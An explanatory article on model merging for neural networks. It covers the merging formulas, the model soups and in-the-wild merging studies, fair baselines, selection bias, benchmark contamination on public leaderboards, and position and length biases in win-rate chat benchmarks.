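# Testing whether merged language models generalise across scenarios and preference benchmarks

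## What model merging is and what is claimed for it

Model merging combines several trained neural networks into one by arithmetic on their weights, the numbers that a network learns in training. It needs no further training, and the merged model is the same size as each original network and takes the same compute to run. Developers of large language models use merging to combine skills that separate teams trained, such as coding and mathematics, and to even out differences between repeated training runs. They often also claim that the merged model generalises better than the models it came from, or behaves more steadily. That claim has several meanings, and a test of one can fail to test the others.

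Merging usually starts from a base model, a network already trained on a very large body of text or images. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, more specific set of data and shifts the weights a little. Fine-tuning the same base model on different data, or on the same data with different settings, produces networks with the same layout but slightly different weights. These are the parent models of a merge. An older way of pooling networks is the ensemble, which runs all of them on every input and combines their outputs. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Model Merging in LLMs, MLLMs, and Beyond* that an ensemble has to keep every one of its models, whereas a merge leaves only one to store and run.

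### The formulas

Write $\theta_0$ for the weights of the base model and $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_K$ for those of the parents. The simplest merge, the model soup, is their plain average:

$$\theta_{\text{soup}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\theta_i$$

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, worked with the change that fine-tuning makes. They subtract the base from each parent to get a task vector, $\tau_i = \theta_i - \theta_0$, and add the task vectors back to the base with a merging coefficient $\lambda$:

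$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_0 + \lambda\sum_{i=1}^{K}\tau_i$$

They pick $\lambda$ by trying values on held-out data. With $\lambda = 1/K$, the formula gives the plain average. *THaLLE-ThaiLLM* (2026), a technical report on small models for finance and the Thai language, states that any weighted average whose coefficients sum to one, even when they are unequal, equals the base plus the task vectors, each multiplied by its coefficient.

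A made-up network with three weights shows what the arithmetic does.

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.0 | 2.0 | −1.0 |
| Parent A | 1.4 | 2.0 | −1.2 |
| Parent B | 1.0 | 1.4 | −0.6 |
| Task vector of A | +0.4 | 0 | −0.2 |
| Task vector of B | 0 | −0.6 | +0.4 |
| Plain average | 1.2 | 1.7 | −0.9 |
| Task arithmetic, $\lambda = 1$ | 1.4 | 1.4 | −0.8 |

Only parent A changed the first weight, and the plain average keeps half of that change. On the third weight, the parents moved in opposite directions, so their changes partly cancel. Later methods mostly try to limit these losses. *TIES-Merging* (Yadav, Tam and colleagues, 2023) introduces TIES, which sets the smallest changes in each task vector to zero, picks for each weight the sign with the larger total, and averages only the changes with that sign. On the third weight, it would keep B's +0.4 and drop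 A's −0.2. *Language Models are Super Mario* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduces DARE, which deletes a random share $p$ of each task vector before the merge and multiplies the rest by $1/(1-p)$, so that the expected change stays the same. *Model Stock* (Jang, Yun and Han, 2024) averages the parents and pulls the result back towards the base model, layer by layer, with a stronger pull when the angle between the task vectors is wider.

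### Why averaging can work

Averaging the weights of two arbitrary networks usually produces a network that performs badly. *Model soups* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) recounts an earlier finding about networks trained from scratch on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. When two networks started from the same random weights and differed only in the order of their training data, their average did no better than guessing. When the two shared the first part of their training, the average lost no accuracy. One reason is that reordering a network's hidden units, along with their connections, leaves its outputs unchanged, so two separately trained networks may use the same position for different functions. In a trained base model, each unit already has a function, and fine-tuning mostly leaves those functions in place.

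Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, set out the usual way of measuring whether two parents are compatible. Walk in a straight line from one to the other, $\theta(\alpha) = (1-\alpha)\theta_1 + \alpha\theta_2$ with $\alpha$ running from 0 to 1, and record the loss $\mathcal{L}$ (the error measure that training reduces) on the way. The loss barrier is the highest point of the walk above the worse of the two ends:

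$$\Delta\mathcal{L} = \max_{\alpha\in[0,1]}\mathcal{L}(\theta(\alpha)) - \max\big(\mathcal{L}(\theta_1), \mathcal{L}(\theta_2)\big)$$

When the barrier is close to zero, researchers call the parents linearly mode connected. Parents from one base model often are, since fine-tuning moves the weights only a short way. Song and Zheng also give a bound for the midpoint, in which $c$ limits how sharply the loss can curve:

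$$\mathcal{L}\big(\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta_1+\theta_2)\big) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mathcal{L}(\theta_1)+\mathcal{L}(\theta_2)\big) \le \frac{c}{8}\,\lVert\theta_1-\theta_2\rVert^2$$

The closer the parents are to each other, the less averaging them can hurt performance. The bound doesn't guarantee any improvement, though. The usual explanation for improvement comes from ensembles. Parents that trained differently make partly different mistakes, so when an ensemble averages their outputs, the other parents tend to outweigh an error that only one makes. If the network behaves almost linearly in the small region between the parents' weights, averaging the weights has nearly the same effect as averaging the outputs.

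Wortsman and colleagues worked out how near the two come. For a two-parent merge with weighting $\alpha$, they approximate the difference in loss between soup and ensemble as

$$\mathcal{L}^{\text{soup}} - \mathcal{L}^{\text{ens}} \approx \frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)}{2}\left(-\frac{d^2\mathcal{L}^{\text{soup}}}{d\alpha^2} + \beta^2\,\mathbb{E}_x \operatorname{Var}\big[\Delta f(x)\big]\right)$$

where $\Delta f(x)$ is the difference between the parents' raw outputs on input $x$, the variance runs over the possible answers as the soup weights them, and $\beta$ is a constant that adjusts the soup's confidence. The first term favours the soup wherever the loss dips between the parents. The variance term always favours the ensemble, but it is small if the parents are similar or the soup is confident. The approximation tracked the measured differences well except for parents fine-tuned at a high learning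 rate (in large steps), which end up far from the base. At those rates plain averaging does badly too.

### The model soups experiments

"Better generalisation" means better results on unfamiliar data, so an experiment must define which data are familiar. Data are in-distribution if they come from the same sources as the data that trained the parent models or that the developer used to choose the merge. They are out-of-distribution if their sources differ in a stated way, such as using another language or containing drawings instead of photographs. The kind of difference matters because a model may cope with one change and fail under another.

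The claim about robustness goes back largely to *Model soups*. Its main experiment fine-tuned CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and captions, on ImageNet 72 times with randomly chosen settings. The usual practice would be to keep only the best of the 72 models. Wortsman and colleagues instead averaged all of them to make a "uniform soup". They also made a "greedy soup" by sorting the models by accuracy on held-out images and adding them one at a time, keeping each only if the accuracy of the average did not fall. The greedy soup kept five models. They then tested all the models on ImageNet and on five further sets of images that differ systematically from ImageNet's, including sketches and photographs of objects in unusual positions.

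| Accuracy, % | ImageNet | Mean of five shifted sets |
|---|---|---|
| Best parent on ImageNet | 80.38 | 47.83 |
| Second-best parent | 79.89 | 43.87 |
| Greedy soup | 81.03 | 50.75 |
| Uniform soup | 79.97 | 51.45 |
| Ensemble | 81.19 | 50.77 |

The greedy soup beat the best parent by 0.65 points on ImageNet and by 2.9 on the shifted images. The uniform soup scored slightly below the best parent on ImageNet but 3.6 points above it on the shifted images. These are striking results for a method that adds no computation at run time, which helps explain why the claim spread. But as the second row of the table shows, two parents only half a point apart on ImageNet were four points apart on the shifted sets, so a good part of any lead over "the best parent" may depend on which parent that is.

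A second experiment allowed for this. The greedy procedure kept 14 of 58 fine-tuned versions of a much larger image model, and the resulting soup scored 85.02% on the shifted sets, against 84.38% for the parent with the best held-out accuracy. The lead shrank to 0.34 points against the parent with the best average on the shifted sets, which no developer could have chosen in advance.

The text experiments in the same work showed much smaller gains. With 32 fine-tuned versions of the language model BERT for each of four classification tasks, the greedy soup equalled its best parent on two tasks and gained 0.5 and 0.7 points on the others. Unlike ensembles, soups also did not improve calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. So the strongest evidence for robustness came from image classifiers merged from parents trained on the same task.

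### Policies, reward models and preferences

Much of what people want from a chat model has no answer key, and developers therefore train and test on preferences. A policy is a language model considered as the producer of responses. A preference pair is two responses to one prompt, with a label for the better one. A reward model gives a response a score $r(x, y)$, for prompt $x$ and response $y$, that should predict human preference. The Bradley–Terry model turns a difference between two scores into a probability:

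$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

Equal scores give 50%, a one-point lead gives about 73%, and a two-point lead gives about 88%. The percentage depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding the same constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change it.

WARM averages reward models, and SALSA averages chat models to get the reference point for preference training. Reward models and chat models are often trained on the same data. Cohere's *Command A* (2025), the technical report on a 111-billion-parameter model for business use, describes how annotators rated two responses to each prompt. Cohere turned unequal ratings into preference pairs and used them to train both the chat model and the reward model. A high score from such a reward model is therefore weak evidence that the chat model would please anyone other than those annotators.

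### Merging in production models

Cohere built Command A by merging models twice. It first trained a general instruction-following model and from it six experts, for code, safety, mathematics, many languages, long documents, and answering from retrieved sources. It averaged the six with hand-tuned weights, trained six new experts from the result by reinforcement learning and preference training, and averaged those. Raising an expert's weight usually helped its own domain, but the damage to other domains was much harder to predict. Cohere tracked about 500 metrics and found that evaluation, rather than merging, was the bottleneck. More complex methods, including task vectors, did not significantly improve on a weighted average.

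Cohere warns that merging experts does not guarantee a model that people prefer, and it trains the merged model further in a "polishing" phase to repair artefacts of the merge and improve style. The human win rates in the report are for the polished model, so they cannot show how much merging contributed. The effect of merging is easier to isolate for the multilingual expert, where Cohere averaged several runs that differed only in their random seed. Averaging helped slightly after supervised training and not at all after preference training.

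Other developers average checkpoints, the snapshots saved during a single training run. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a released base model that is a weighted average of the last six checkpoints, and credits the averaging with better robustness and generalisation. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) compared 22 merged checkpoints with the unmerged one already intended for release. It found small gains in German but kept the unmerged checkpoint as the primary model. Skills can also be pooled through on-policy distillation, in which a model generates outputs and learns from a teacher's feedback on them. *From Parameters to Behaviors* (Cai, Gu and colleagues, 2026) notes that DeepSeek-V4, Nemotron-Cascade 2 and GLM-5 use this method.

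### Retention, transfer and consistency

Developers use "robust" and "generalises" for claims that need different evidence. One such claim is retention, which means that the merged model keeps its parents' skills. The evidence for it is the merged model's score on each task divided by the score of the parent that specialised in that task. For image classifiers, Ilharco and colleagues found 98.9% retention on average when merging two task vectors, and 91.2% for the best merge of all eight. Retention can be far worse, as Yadav and colleagues found when they merged versions of the language model T5-large that had each learned a different task. The specialists averaged 88.8, while the model merged by plain averaging scored 59.6 and the one merged with TIES scored 76.9.

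Some developers claim that a merged model outperforms every one of its parents, not just that it retains their abilities. Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025) tested this claim in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, using four base models, twelve public fine-tuned versions of each, and sixteen benchmarks. Of the six merging methods they tested, only task arithmetic reliably produced models that outperformed every parent, and the gain averaged over the benchmarks was generally below 1%. Gains on standard benchmarks do not show how a merged model would perform on new kinds of data.

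The claim of transfer is that the merged model does better than its parents on out-of-distribution data. It is supported if the merged model beats its best parent on data that played no part in training or in choosing the merge. Transfer and retention can move in opposite directions, as when the uniform soup lost accuracy on ImageNet but gained it on the shifted images. Yadav and colleagues report out-of-domain gains for TIES of 1.0 and 4.4 points on two sizes of T5, but these are gains over the strongest other merging method, so they rank the methods and do not show that merging beats a parent.

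Consistency means that the model behaves the same way when the context changes in ways that should make no difference, such as a rewording of the question. Supporting a claim of consistency requires testing several variants of the same item and counting how often the behaviour agrees across them, for both the merged model and its parents. Accuracy alone is not enough, because a model that answers 80% of questions correctly in each of two wordings may be right on the same questions both times, or it may change between right and wrong on as many as 40% of them. Averaging evens out differences between training runs that come from the random seed, but a single model can still change its answer with the wording.

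## Which models to compare a merged model with, and how to choose the merge fairly

Each of these claims rests on a difference between two scores, so its meaning depends on which model the merged model is compared with. Hitit and colleagues merged twelve public fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. Averaged over sixteen benchmarks, the merged model scored 2.8 percentage points above the average parent, 1.6 above the base model, and 0.6 below the parent that they list as the strongest. A developer could truthfully report any one of these figures, and a reader's opinion of the merge would depend on which one they saw.

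### Six comparison models

**The base model.** Fine-tuning often lowers a model's general scores. Across the four base models in Hitit and colleagues' study, only a quarter of the parents scored higher than their base. Merging can undo this damage just by moving the weights back towards the base. If $K$ task vectors have equal length and are at right angles to each other, their average is $1/\sqrt{K}$ as long as each one, or 29% for twelve parents. A merged model might therefore beat most of its parents because it has lost most of what they learned. That explanation fails if the merged model also beats the base model.

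One baseline is the mean of the parents' scores, which is what a developer would expect from picking a parent at random. A merged model that only equals this mean is a compromise between its parents. The mean is a weak standard when the parents differ a lot, because a developer with any test data would not pick at random. It is more reasonable when the parents are runs that differ only in their random seed, because nobody can rank those in advance.

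A merged model may do well only because one of its parents is good, in which case the developer could have used that parent alone. The merge should therefore be compared with the parent that scores best on the selection data, because the developer would have picked that one. Comparing it with the parent that scores best on the test data is stricter, since that parent's score includes some luck. A merge of specialists must also be compared with each specialist on that specialist's subject.

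The comparison also depends on how long the parent models were trained. *From Memorization to Parameter Interference* (2025) reports that overtrained parents make worse merges, because late in training they mostly memorise a small share of difficult examples, and merging loses most of what they memorised. A developer may therefore stop training the parents early to get a better merge. Those parents could be weaker than fully trained ones, so beating them is less convincing evidence that the merge is good.

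**One model trained on the pooled data.** A merged model draws on the data of all its parents, so any lead over a single parent might come from the additional data. To test this, the developer fine-tunes the base model once on all the data together, and tunes the settings of that run as carefully as those of the merge. The comparison matters most for tasks that need several skills at once, which Song and Zheng recommend for testing whether a merged model outperforms every parent. For example, a model that has learned both mathematics and Thai should answer mathematics questions in Thai better than a parent that has learned only one, however it learned them. Researchers have made the comparison for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, but it is often impossible for public checkpoints, whose training data may be private. The developer can then still say that merging was the best option available,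 but not that it beats joint training.

**An ensemble.** For language models that share a vocabulary, an ensemble averages the parents' probabilities for the next token (a word or piece of a word) at each step:

$$p_{\text{ens}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $x$ is the prompt and $y_{<t}$ is the response so far. The comparison separates the benefit of having several different models from any benefit of averaging their weights. In the main model soups experiment, the greedy soup nearly equalled the ensemble, so it got almost all of that benefit. If a merged model clearly beats the ensemble, the cancelling of errors cannot be the whole explanation, and the pull back towards the base model becomes a likelier one. Ensembles are easiest to build for reward models, which output a single score.

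One baseline is **a single model given the same compute**, trained in one run from the same base model. The total includes training all $K$ parents, which takes roughly $K$ times as much compute as training one, and scoring the candidates in any search over merges. If longer training would only overfit, the developer can use the compute to try more settings and keep the best run. If the parents differ only in their settings, the best parent already serves as this baseline. If they are checkpoints from one run, the natural baseline is a later checkpoint.

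### The in-the-wild study

Hitit and colleagues tested whether merging works on models that nobody had trained to be merged. They took two Llama models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and two from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, with 4 and 8 billion. For each, they downloaded twelve fine-tuned versions from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The versions of the smaller Llama model included models for mathematics, safety and home automation, and one for evaluating offers from the television programme *Shark Tank*.

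They drew fifteen random subsets of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 parents, also merged all twelve, and used the same subsets for every method. They reported the average over the fifteen subsets instead of the best one, so that the result wouldn't depend on a lucky choice of parents.

The six methods were task arithmetic, TIES, Model Stock and three that break each layer's weight changes into separate directions. Of these three, TSV-Merge keeps the strongest directions from each parent and removes the overlap between them. Iso-C makes all directions equally strong. Subspace Boosting strengthens the weaker directions, and Hitit and colleagues applied it on top of task arithmetic and TIES. The table gives the average change in accuracy from the base model, in percentage points, with the share of merges that beat the base in brackets.

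| Method | 2 parents | 4 parents | 8 parents | 12 parents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic | −0.02 (49%) | +0.50 (88%) | +0.87 (100%) | +1.02 (100%) |
| Model Stock | +0.02 (53%) | +0.06 (77%) | +0.10 (82%) | +0.13 (100%) |
| TIES | +0.11 (78%) | +0.14 (85%) | +0.17 (85%) | +0.13 (75%) |
| TSV-Merge | −1.41 (22%) | −1.75 (22%) | −2.00 (17%) | −2.36 (0%) |
| Iso-C | −0.47 (33%) | −1.23 (30%) | −2.70 (10%) | −5.36 (0%) |
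| Task arithmetic with Subspace Boosting | −4.52 (23%) | −2.55 (58%) | +0.43 (86%) | +1.07 (100%) |

Only task arithmetic gave reliable gains of any size, and they grew with the number of parents. Adding Subspace Boosting to it made small merges much worse and hardly changed large ones. The percentages are weaker evidence than they look, because any two sets of ten parents from a pool of twelve share at least eight, so fifteen successes with such sets are far from independent.

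Despite its name, the winning method was a plain average of the parents, because the merging software divided the sum of the task vectors by their number and Hitit and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 1. The task vectors were nearly at right angles, so the average stayed close to the base model. When they turned the division off, accuracy fell quickly as $\lambda$ rose.

The settings for each method were chosen by average accuracy on the same benchmarks used to report its results. This probably raised task arithmetic's reported accuracy only slightly, since its accuracy barely changed across $\lambda$ values from 0.1 to 1.9. TIES was much more sensitive to its settings, so its small gains are less trustworthy.

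The comparison with the best parent has a more serious problem, because in Hitit and colleagues' figures for single checkpoints, at least two parents on each of the four base models score above the one labelled best. This contradicts their report that merging all twelve parents beat the best one by 0.82, 1.72 and 1.49 points on three of the base models and fell 0.58 short on the fourth. For Qwen3 4B, they list the best parent at 54.5% and the base at 55.3%, yet also report that a quarter of the parents beat the base and three quarters beat the "best" parent. Since some Qwen3 4B parents did beat the base, the merge's lead over the true best parent must be smaller than its 0.88-point lead over the base, and may not exist. The evidence that merging beat the base is therefore much firmer than the evidence that it beat every parent.

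The researchers did not compare the merged models with a pooled-data model, an ensemble or a model with equal compute. They also did not measure preferences. The benchmarks measured accuracy, mostly on multiple-choice questions, and the researchers left out chat templates, which mark where each speaker's turn begins. A merged model could gain a point on such a test and still write replies that people like less.

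### Behaviour and internal measures

The in-the-wild study used a mixed set of parents. Two strong parents with complementary skills might give better results. Sigrist and Waldis (2025), in *A Pipeline to Assess Merging Methods via Behavior and Internals*, merged the instruction-following version of Qwen2.5 7B with either its mathematics version or its coding version. They used five merging methods and tested the merged models on five difficult benchmarks covering reasoning, competition mathematics, long texts and expert knowledge.

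The merged models mostly scored between their two parents. SLERP, which moves between two sets of weights along an arc instead of a straight line, did best and beat both parents on some subtasks. TIES alone and DARE combined with TIES often scored below both parents. Merges like these would usually beat the worse parent and lose to the better one, so whether merging appears to help depends on which parent they are compared with.

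Sigrist and Waldis also trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict linguistic properties from the last layer's activations, the numbers that the layer computes for a given text. Many merged models outdid both parents on this measure, especially on morphology (word structure) and syntax, and especially when one parent was the mathematics model. Even the strongest correlations between probe scores and benchmark scores, again for morphology and syntax, were weak, ranging from 0.14 to 0.33, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. A probe can detect information that the model never uses, so better probe scores are poor evidence for better answers. The experiment covers only one model family and two pairs of parents, too few to show whether the correlations are as weak elsewhere.

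### How picking the best merge inflates its score

Merging takes so little compute that a developer can make dozens of merges with different parents, methods and coefficients, score them all, and publish the one that scores highest. Selection bias will then make the published score too high on average, even if the developer measured every score correctly.

Suppose that twenty merged models all have a true accuracy of 60%, and that the developer scores each on 500 questions. Luck in the choice of questions gives each score a standard error, its typical distance from the true value, of

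$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{500}} \approx 0.022$$

or about 2.2 points. With independent errors, the highest of twenty scores lies on average 1.87 standard errors above the true value. The winner would appear to reach about 64%, four points more than it deserves. With a hundred merges the excess would be about 5.5 points. On new questions the winner would average 60% again.

In practice the errors are not independent, because all the merges answer the same questions. If the 500 questions happen to be easy, every score rises, and that helps no merge to win. Merges from the same parents also tend to get the same questions right. If the errors of any two merges have correlation $\rho$, the expected excess shrinks to roughly

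$$1.87\,\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}$$

For two models with the same accuracy $p$, the correlation follows from the share $d$ of questions that one of them answers correctly and the other does not:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{d}{2p(1-p)}$$

A $d$ of 12% gives a $\rho$ of 0.75 and an excess of about two points. That is still more than any average gain over a base model in the in-the-wild study, although that study measures gains more precisely because its sixteen benchmarks together have far more than 500 questions.

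*Mixup Model Merge* (2025) introduces a method that draws the mixing ratio at random, and lists as a limitation that a user may need several attempts to get a satisfactory model. A score from such a method is hard to interpret unless the developer also reports the number of attempts.

### Choosing on one benchmark and reporting on others

For a fair comparison, the developer has to choose the merge on one set of data and report its score on another. They can use the selection data as often as necessary, but have to settle on one merge before scoring anything on the reporting data. Choosing the parents, choosing the merging method and deciding when to stop searching all count as selection. The developer also has to use the selection data to identify the best parent for comparison.

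It helps to score the merged model and its rival on the same reporting questions and count their disagreements. Let $b$ be the number of questions that only the merged model gets right, $c$ the number that only the rival gets right, and $n$ the total. Then

$$\text{lead} = \frac{b-c}{n}, \qquad \text{standard error} \approx \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

With 500 questions, $b = 35$ and $c = 25$, the merged model leads by 2 points with a standard error of 1.5, so the lead could easily be due to chance.

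Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran an early test with separate data in *Checkpoint Merging via Bayesian Optimization in LLM Pretraining*. They merged two neighbouring checkpoints of Baichuan2 7B, a Chinese model, saved after 2.20 and 2.42 trillion tokens of pretraining. They searched for the merging coefficient with Bayesian optimisation, which fits a curve with a margin of uncertainty to the scores so far, tries a coefficient that looks promising on that curve, and repeats. They chose the coefficient on C-Eval, a set of Chinese exam questions in 52 subjects, then tested the merge on CMMLU, another Chinese knowledge test; MMLU, which covers academic subjects in English; and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. For comparison, they also chose a separate coefficient for each of these benchmarks, using that benchmark's data.

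| Accuracy, % | CMMLU | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint at 2.20 trillion tokens | 56.29 | 51.27 | 19.64 |
| Checkpoint at 2.42 trillion tokens | 56.78 | 53.97 | 21.00 |
| Merge, coefficient chosen on the same benchmark | 56.97 | 54.56 | 24.32 |
| Merge, coefficient chosen on C-Eval | 56.91 | 55.29 | 24.40 |

The merge chosen on C-Eval beat the better checkpoint by 0.1, 1.3 and 3.4 points on benchmarks that weren't used to choose its coefficient, so a lucky choice of coefficient can't explain those gains. It also did about as well as the merges chosen on each benchmark's own data, and better on MMLU, which suggests that the finer differences between coefficients were mostly noise. Liu and colleagues sum the absolute differences between the last two rows and report 1.05, though the figures come to 0.87. They treat a low total as a sign of good generalisation. A low total does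 show that the choice of selection data mattered little, but a merge that performed equally poorly either way would also get one.

Other figures in the study show how noisy the scores are. The checkpoint at 2.20 trillion tokens scores 19.64% on GSM8K in this comparison but 21.99% in another, and using the higher figure reduces the merge's lead from 3.4 points to 2.4. When Liu and colleagues chose the coefficient on only a quarter of the C-Eval selection data, the merge scored 56.61% on C-Eval, compared with 56.23% when they used all of it. The merge's lead of 0.1 points on CMMLU is well within such fluctuations.

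The same experiments also compared a merged model with one trained for longer. A merge of the checkpoints at 1.98 and 2.20 trillion tokens scored 56.65% on C-Eval, while the checkpoint at 2.42 trillion scored 54.82%. However, the researchers tried 55 pairs, and another comparison in the paper gives 55.63% for this same pair and merging method, so the advantage over longer training may be closer to 0.8 points than to 1.8.

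Liu and colleagues also tried 100 coefficients spread over the whole range and counted how many produced a merged model that beat the better parent, a check that other developers could copy. For the checkpoints at 2.20 and 2.42 trillion tokens, 76% did. For an earlier pair, where one checkpoint was much stronger than the other, only 13% did. If most coefficients work, the gain hardly depends on the search, but a gain that appears at only a few coefficients needs to be confirmed on fresh data.

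### Merges on public leaderboards

Public leaderboards make it hard to separate selection from reporting, because anyone can choose a merge using the same scores the leaderboard publishes. For example, Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard ranked open models on a fixed set of public benchmarks. According to *From Memorization to Parameter Interference*, many of its top models came from merging.

Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024), in *ConStat*, developed a test for inflated scores. They call a model contaminated if it does better on a benchmark than its results on similar questions would predict, whatever the cause. The similar questions can be rewordings of the originals, new questions in the same style, or a different benchmark for the same skill. Twenty reference models take both tests, and their scores give a curve $H$ that converts a score on the similar questions into an expected score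 on the original benchmark. The inflation is then

$$\delta = S_{\text{original}} - H(S_{\text{similar}})$$

In the researchers' illustration, a model scores 60% on the similar questions, which corresponds to an expected score of 37% on the original benchmark. It actually scores 72% there, so its score is inflated by 35 percentage points. Using new questions in the same style, the method also detected 98% of the models that the researchers had contaminated on purpose.

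Dekoninck and colleagues applied the test to the three 7-billion-parameter models that ranked highest on the leaderboard on 4 May 2024. All three had scores on GSM8K and two other benchmarks that were inflated by more than 10 points each, relative to different benchmarks for the same skills. That evidence is not conclusive, because a change of format can have the same effect. Microsoft's Phi-2 showed an inflation of 36 points on GSM8K, which the researchers attributed to the substitute test's multiple-choice format. But the three leading models also scored about 9 points too high on GSM8K relative to new questions in the same style, which a change of format does not explain.

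The researchers suggest that selecting from thousands of models may be the cause, and that merging makes the problem worse because people often choose merge settings by benchmark score. They did not establish that the three models were merges, or separate the effect of selection from the effect of leaked test questions.

A merged model can also inherit contamination from a parent model. In the Hugging Face discussion *[FLAG] Garrulus and Turdus based models*, a user reported that every 7-billion-parameter model then ranked above NeuralBeagle14-7B appeared to be contaminated. Several were merges that included Turdus, whose author had acknowledged that it was contaminated.

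NeuralBeagle14-7B soon came under suspicion as well. *The Unintended Consequences of Model Merging in the AI Landscape*, by the user rishiraj, describes how people had used Marcoroni-7B-v3 in many merges before suspicions about its GSM8K score became widely known. Another participant traced NeuralBeagle14-7B back to that model through a series of merges and fine-tunes. The maker of NeuralBeagle14-7B agreed that such models, including his own, should be flagged, and said he was embarrassed to have spread them without knowing. He also thought the merges still seemed better than uncontaminated models. These are users' claims, and nobody in the discussion measured how many points the leak added.

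Preference training can also leak benchmark data into a model. According to the discussion *Potential data contamination with regards to ultrafeedback-binarized and Nectar datasets*, both preference datasets contain prompts from TruthfulQA, one of the leaderboard's benchmarks. A developer who never used either dataset could still publish an affected merge if a parent model, or a parent's parent, was trained on one of them.

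Merging may dilute such a leak if only one parent has it, since merging loses most of what a single parent memorised in late training. A leak that several parents share should survive better, because averaging preserves the changes that their task vectors have in common. Parents seem to have commonly shared training data. In *Disconcerting Perception Surrounding Invisible "Merge" Due to Open LLM Leaderboard Defaults*, a leaderboard user, gate369, complained that the site hid merges by default. A member of the leaderboard team replied that many merges combined models fine-tuned on almost the same data, and that it was nearly impossible to reconstruct the history of "merges of merges of merges of deleted models". The team member added that, after a few rounds of merging and fine-tuning, good benchmark results often did not carry over to actual use.

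Hiding merges on a leaderboard works only if developers label them. In a later discussion, *merged models marked as non merged in the leaderboard*, a user complained that some developers had not done so, and the leaderboard team offered to flag any models that people reported. A developer who knows the parents can run the ConStat test on them as well as on the merged model. If a parent's score is also inflated, the merged model probably inherited the inflation. If only the merged model's score is inflated, the search for a winning merge is the likelier cause.

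## Win-rate benchmarks for merged chat models

To test chat models on requests with no answer key, such as a request for advice or a story, developers usually have a strong language model judge which of two responses to the same prompt is better. The win rate is the share of prompts on which the judge picks the tested model's response, with a tie counted as half, so 50% means that the two models are level. Merging often changes the win rate by only a few points, and longer responses or a different judge can change it by a similar amount.

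### From prompts to a score

MT-Bench has 80 questions in eight categories, such as writing, coding and mathematics. The model answers each question and then a follow-up in the same conversation. GPT-4 grades both responses from 1 to 10, and the score is the average of the 160 grades. Researchers can also have GPT-4 compare two models' responses, which gives a win rate instead of a grade.

AlpacaEval 2 has 805 fairly simple English instructions. As Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) explain in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, the tested model and a baseline model, GPT-4 Turbo, each respond to every instruction. GPT-4 Turbo also serves as the judge and gives a probability $p_i$ that the tested model's response to instruction $i$ is the better one. The score is the average probability:

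$$\text{win rate} = \frac{100}{805}\sum_{i=1}^{805} p_i$$

The baseline scores 50% against itself, and swapping the two models turns a score of 30% into 70%.

Arena-Hard has 500 technical queries from 250 groups of related topics. *Dynamic Model Merging Made Slim* (Du and Lin, 2026) describes the usual set-up, in which GPT-4 Turbo compares each response with one from an early version of GPT-4.

| | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
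|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 80 questions, two turns each | 805 instructions | 500 queries |
| Judge | GPT-4, June 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023 |
| Baseline | None | GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023 | GPT-4, March 2023 |
| Score | Average grade, 1 to 10 | Win rate, usually corrected for length | Win rate |

Researchers still use the first two benchmarks in 2026. Du and Lin report results on both, as does *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026), a paper on preference training. Du and Lin also describe Arena-Hard but don't include it in their ten benchmarks for language models. Keeping the same old judge makes scores from different years comparable, but researchers sometimes substitute another, so two MT-Bench results may not measure the same thing.

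The main evidence that win-rate scores reflect human preferences comes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare the responses of two unnamed models. Across 38 models, the ranking by AlpacaEval's plain win rate had a correlation of 0.94 with the site's ranking, and correcting for response length raised it to 0.98. However, win rates on the AlpacaEval leaderboard range from about 2% to 50%, while the gap between a merged model and its best parent is usually much smaller. A judge that can tell weak models from strong ones may still be poor at ranking a merged model against that parent.

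A strong baseline can also make a merged model's lead over its parent look smaller. Suppose a merged model wins 54% of direct comparisons with its parent, and the parent wins 20% against GPT-4 Turbo. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the merged model would then win about 22.7% against GPT-4 Turbo. If the parent won only 5%, the merged model would win about 5.8%. Comparing the merged model directly with its parent avoids this shrinkage.

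### Position, length and style

A judge has position bias if it favours a response for being shown first or second. If it picks the first response in 60% of pairs of equally good responses, a merged model whose responses always came first would score 60% against an equal rival. AlpacaEval randomises the order, which brings the expected score back to 50%, but position bias still adds noise and shrinks the measured difference between unequal models. If position alone decides 30% of the verdicts and the merged model wins 60% of the others, its expected score is $0.7 \times 60 + 0.3 \times 50 = 57\%$. A developer can instead have the judge compare every pair in both orders and count contradictory verdicts as ties, but this takes twice as many judgements.

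Length bias can be much larger. Dubois and colleagues told models to be as concise as possible or to give as much detail as possible. GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own ordinary responses was 22.9% when concise and 64.3% when detailed.

They correct for this with a regression, a formula fitted to the judge's past verdicts. It estimates the probability that tested model $m$ beats baseline $b$ on instruction $x$ as

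$$P = \operatorname{logistic}\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m - \theta_b}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi_{m,b}\tanh\Big(\frac{\ell_m - \ell_b}{s}\Big)}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}\Big)$$

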